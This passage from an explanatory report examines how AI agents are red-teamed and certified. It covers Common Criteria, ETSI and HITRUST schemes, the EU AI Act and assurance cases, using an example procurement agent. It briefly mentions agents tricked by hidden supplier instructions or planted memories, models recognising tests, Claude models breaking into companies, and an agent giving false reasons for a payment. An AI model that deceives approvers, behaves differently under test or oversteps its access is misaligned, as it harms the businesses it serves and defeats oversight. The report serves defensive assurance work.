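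The criticism is hard to dismiss, because a company can truthfully say that experts red teamed its product after two of them tried it for an afternoon. Practitioners accept much of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and list how to standardise methods among their open questions. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic's researchers called the science of such tests "new and far from mature", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

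A better reply is that the criticism applies mostly to tests that find no problems. The outdated video component was a real vulnerability, and Microsoft's testers found it without an agreed standard. Public trackers and contests answer another part of the criticism, because the product's developer doesn't control the testing.

Agreed standards could also make matters worse if they prescribed the attacks. A standard list of attacks is a fixed list, and Nasr and colleagues have shown how little a good score on one can mean. It would be safer to standardise what testers have to report:

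- the version of the whole system, including its tools and safeguards
- who attacked it, what they knew about its defences, and how much time and computing power they had
- how many different inputs they used, and how often they repeated each one
- who or what judged the results, and how often that judge is wrong
- whether the model showed signs of recognising the test
- what the developers changed afterwards, and whether the testers then used fresh inputs

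A buyer who gets no answers to these questions can still learn from any failures in the report, but should not treat a clean result as evidence that failures are rare.

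## What can a security certificate say about an AI system?

Few buyers have the time or skill to question a vendor about its red teaming, and many would rather see a certificate, an assessor's signed statement that something meets stated requirements. An assessor can attest to three quite different things:

| What the assessor attests | Example for the procurement agent | What makes it out of date |
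|---|---|---|
| An organisation follows a process | The vendor reviews every change to the agent and investigates every incident | The vendor stops doing so |
| One version of a product has stated properties | Version 4.2 cannot pay an account that is missing from the approved list | A new version or setting |
| A measured failure rate lies below a limit | Version 4.2 pays fewer than 0.3% of forged invoices of the kinds tested | A new version, new kinds of invoice or better attackers |

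Standards bodies already treat some of these as separate jobs. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a report for the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, lists separate standards for testing, for certifying products and for certifying management systems.

Security certificates rarely set a limit on failure rates, but some do. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies fingerprint and face readers only if they accept a stranger at most once in 10,000 attempts. A laboratory can check this because it knows whose finger is on the sensor. It tests fake fingerprints separately, because the error rate for honest strangers is of little use in predicting how often a determined impostor would succeed. To certify the procurement agent this way, somebody would first have to decide which payments count as wrong. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a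 wrong payment would then support the 0.3% limit, but only for invoices like the ones in the test.

### A fixed version and a written target

The Common Criteria, whose points system ranks attacks by the resources they need, are the best-known standard for certifying products. The vendor writes a security target, which identifies the exact product and version, the threats it should resist, the conditions in which customers will use it and the security functions it provides. An independent laboratory examines the design, tests the functions and looks for ways to defeat them. A government-backed body then reviews the work and issues the certificate. Evaluation levels from 1 to 7 describe how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product, so a product at level 4 isn't necessarily more secure than one at level 2.

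In October 2002, Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one named fix earned a level 4 certificate. The security target followed a US government profile meant to protect a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" against casual or accidental breaches. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that this description hardly fit a computer connected to the internet. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who saw only "level 4" could easily have thought it covered serious attackers.

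The fixed version and the written target are both problems when certifying an AI agent. The vendor can record which model, prompt and tools the laboratory tested, but an agent that saves memories starts to differ from the tested version as soon as it is in use. The vendor could avoid this by switching memory off in the certified configuration, but the certificate would not cover customers who switched it back on.

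The target needs requirements that a laboratory can judge as met or unmet. "The agent cannot pay an unlisted account" is a good requirement if ordinary payment software enforces it. A laboratory cannot use testing to confirm a requirement such as "The agent never obeys a supplier's hidden instruction."

Under Common Criteria, a certifier can extend a certificate to a minor update without a new evaluation, after the vendor describes what it changed and how this affects security. This works when engineers can trace which functions a change affects. A new model can alter any of the agent's answers, so the vendor would struggle to argue that the change is minor. A full evaluation often takes many months, whereas Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos 5.1 about two months after publishing its September test report.

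A laboratory could still certify the conventional software around the model, such as the harness and the payment system.

### What the AI schemes cover in late 2026

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems and correct problems. Certifiers audit the organisation, and a certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks. A company whose model is easy to attack can pass if it assesses and manages the weakness as its own procedures require.

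Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned this certificate. The auditors had not certified how its models would behave, so Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real companies doesn't show that the auditors were wrong. A good management process should arguably lead a company to investigate and publish such incidents.

ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the EU recognises, offers a more technical baseline. It was first published in April 2025 as a specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles divided into 72 items (ETSI, 2025). A revised version became a European standard, EN 304 223, in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

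ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) deals with several of the problems that make AI hard to certify. It requires developers and operators to review threats whenever someone adds or changes a setting, and it requires operators to log what the system does. It recommends, but does not require, that operators watch for gradual changes in behaviour and that a major update be treated as a new model that needs fresh security tests.

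Another item requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". It sets no acceptable success rate for attacks, and elsewhere the standard warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after safeguards. An assessor therefore has to decide how many attacks can succeed before a system fails the requirement. ETSI left guidance on evaluation to a separate specification, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

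Neither of the two NIST projects that people sometimes list among AI certifications is a certification. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), the preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), applies an existing voluntary framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It isn't intended to replace existing frameworks. The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), and NIST was still reviewing them in mid-November.

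The other project, COSAiS, will select and adapt safeguards from SP 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies use, to create sets called overlays. NIST plans five, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. By 2 December it had published only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. A September executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so COSAiS is now COSIS and the profile is now the Cyber SI Profile. Both still cover ordinary AI systems.

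A company can now buy a security certificate for a deployed AI system from HITRUST, a US organisation best known for certifying companies that handle health data. HITRUST checks up to 44 AI security requirements and accepts generative, predictive and older rule-based systems, according to its specification. The certificate does not cover other AI risks such as privacy, ethics and transparency. HITRUST at first sold it only together with one of its wider assessments, but its *AI trust requires more than AI ambition* announces a standalone version.

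The assessor scores how mature each safeguard is. For the more demanding version, ai2, HITRUST (2024) set the pass mark at an average of 62 across the AI requirements. Suppose that all 44 apply, and that a company scores 100 on 28 of them and zero on the other 16:

(28 × 100 + 16 × 0) / 44 ≈ 64

By that rule alone, the company would pass with more than a third of the safeguards missing. HITRUST also requires an average of 62 in each broader area of security, which makes this less likely. But a buyer still needs to see the individual scores, because a missing safeguard may be one that matters for the buyer's agent.

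HITRUST accepts that a safeguard can work as designed and no longer be sufficient, so it revises its requirements as threats change. *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* reports that, by HITRUST's own analysis, its requirements covered over 97% of threats in the second quarter of 2026. That figure measures how many threats the requirements address, not the share of attacks a certified system would stop.

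### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. David C's recruitment system would probably qualify, but the procurement agent probably would not. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

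Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers some failures that older definitions of a security incident miss. Its cybersecurity rule concerns "unauthorised third parties", but its robustness rule also covers errors and faults that nobody caused deliberately. The article requires an "appropriate" level of both without setting numerical thresholds, and the EU expects technical standards to supply the detail.

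The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once the rules apply, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will be able to assess themselves, so a declaration of conformity often won't mean that an outsider has tested the system.

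The Act also requires a provider to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't count. A recruitment system could therefore retrain itself each month within documented limits, but its provider would need a new assessment before using it to choose whom to dismiss.

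This works for changes that somebody decides to make. If an attacker plants a false memory in the recruitment system, the change may be substantial, but the provider won't know that it has anything to assess.

### Approving changes in advance

US medical regulators have worked out the idea of planned changes in more detail. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking again each time. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts:

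1. A description of the modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make.
2. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed criteria and release the update.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper describes hypothetical intensive care software that reads patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies, and can release an update if it passes the agreed tests. If the manufacturer then discovers that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the FDA has to review that new claim, however well the prediction works,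 because the plan didn't cover it.

The FDA approves a range of versions instead of a single one, which it can do because the purpose and the tests stay fixed. The approval does not cover an update that fails the tests, even if the plan describes that kind of change.

The owners of the procurement agent could write a similar plan:

| Change | What the plan would require |
|---|---|
| Replace the model with a newer one | Fresh test invoices, a new round of adaptive attacks and a false-payment rate no higher than before |
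| Accept invoices in another language | A separate test on invoices that speakers of that language have checked |
| Remember a supplier's opening hours | A fixed format that leaves no room for instructions |
| Add a tool, raise a spending limit or remember new bank details | Outside the plan, so a person must approve it |

Testing a replacement model can take thousands of runs. Suppose the old model pays 1% of forged invoices and the company wants to know if the new one pays 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company needs about 1,800 independent runs of each model.

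The method suits this agent because the agent has a narrow job and ordinary software limits what it can do. A general-purpose agent, which might book travel and then edit a company's code, has no single purpose for a regulator to hold constant, so a plan would need tests for every kind of work it might do. Attackers also try to fool an agent, which patients don't do to a heart monitor. The method therefore seems likely to work for particular uses of an agent, with the company that deploys it writing the plan, but not for the agent as a general product.

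### Checking all the time

A change plan still depends on somebody noticing the change. ETSI (2026) argues that one-time audits are "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that change through updates, retraining and new data. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, January 2026) describes an alternative.

An organisation collects the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to its system, then translates them into measurements with thresholds. Software takes these measurements from the running system, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's status. If the system fails to meet a threshold, the organisation corrects it, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked. Either the organisation or an outsider can do the assessment. In one version of the process, a certifier can issue the conformity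 status and later revoke it. ETSI expects future standards to require something like this method, though it notes that the AI Act does not.

Continuous auditing can still be slow to detect rare failures. Suppose the procurement agent handles 10,000 invoices a day and staff check 100 of them at random. A change in its memory raises its error rate from 0.1% to 1%. The company sets its alarm to go off at three errors in any 300 checked invoices, because a lower threshold would cause too many false alarms. After three days, there is only a 58% chance that the alarm has gone off, and the agent has made about 300 errors. Checking every invoice with software would detect errors much sooner, but only those the software can recognise.

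A requirement can also lose its meaning when it is translated into measurements. A company might turn "resists attacks" into "blocks 99% of a stored list of attacks", which is easy to measure every hour but, as Nasr and colleagues found, may offer almost no protection against an attacker who adapts. Continuous auditing is better at catching drift than at showing that a system was secure to begin with.

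### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have long written them, usually calling them safety cases. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each.

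The procurement agent's owners might claim that it can't lose more than $104,000 a year through payments that nobody approved. The case could rest on three smaller claims:

- The payment software releases at most $2,000 a week without a person's approval, and 52 × $2,000 = $104,000. The evidence is a code review and tests.
- The agent has no other way to move money or commit the company to pay. The evidence is a review of its permissions and contracts.
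- The agent can't change the limit or approve its own requests. The evidence is an attempt by testers to make it do so.

None of this depends on how the model behaves. To claim a much smaller loss, the company needs evidence about the model, such as clean test runs, and has to state its assumption that real invoices resemble the tested ones. When the provider replaces the model, that part of the case needs new evidence, but the $104,000 limit still stands. A reader can also see what the case leaves out, such as the possibility that someone in finance approves a large payment because the agent gave a false reason for it.

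People writing a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, can end up just collecting support for what everyone already believes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire, and he found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An assurance case for an AI agent needs someone whose job is to attack the argument and who has the power to delay the launch.

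### Do certificates help buyers or mislead them?

Certificates can also mislead buyers. In a 2011 paper, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify its customers, so the seal was most attractive to sites that could not earn trust in other ways. The same could happen with AI if vendors choose and pay the assessor and decide how narrowly to define the product. Certification also costs money that a small vendor might have spent on isolating its agent properly.

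Buyers argue that without certificates, every customer sends its own questionnaire, the vendor answers the same questions hundreds of times, and a small company with no security staff has to take the salesperson's word. The AI Standards Hub expects the ETSI standard to give organisations a baseline that they can cite in contracts and supplier checks. ETSI has also mapped its requirements to NIST's draft profile and to Singapore's guidelines, so a vendor might be able to collect some of the evidence once and reuse it.

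Basic certificates have a fairly good record in ordinary security. Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, covers five safeguards, such as installing updates and limiting administrator accounts. The government reports that organisations with these safeguards make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful companies are more likely to seek the certificate, so the safeguards don't account for the whole difference. But the certificate would help insurers predict claims even if it only identified careful companies.

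Both arguments are compatible with a certificate that makes a modest claim that buyers can check. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* advise buyers to obtain the provider's audit report or certificate and look for gaps relevant to their own use. A buyer of the procurement agent would check whether the assessor examined the payment tools or only the chat window, and whether memory was on during the assessment. A buyer who won't check these details would probably be safer with no AI certificate than with one that sounds comprehensive.

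Insurers also face the risk of many claims at once, which better certificates for individual companies would not solve. They can cover burglaries because few customers are burgled on the same night, but one malicious web page could affect many certified companies at once if their agents share a model. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so insurers can already decline the risk. An insurer that wants to accept it needs to know which model each customer uses and how much each agent can spend without a person's approval.
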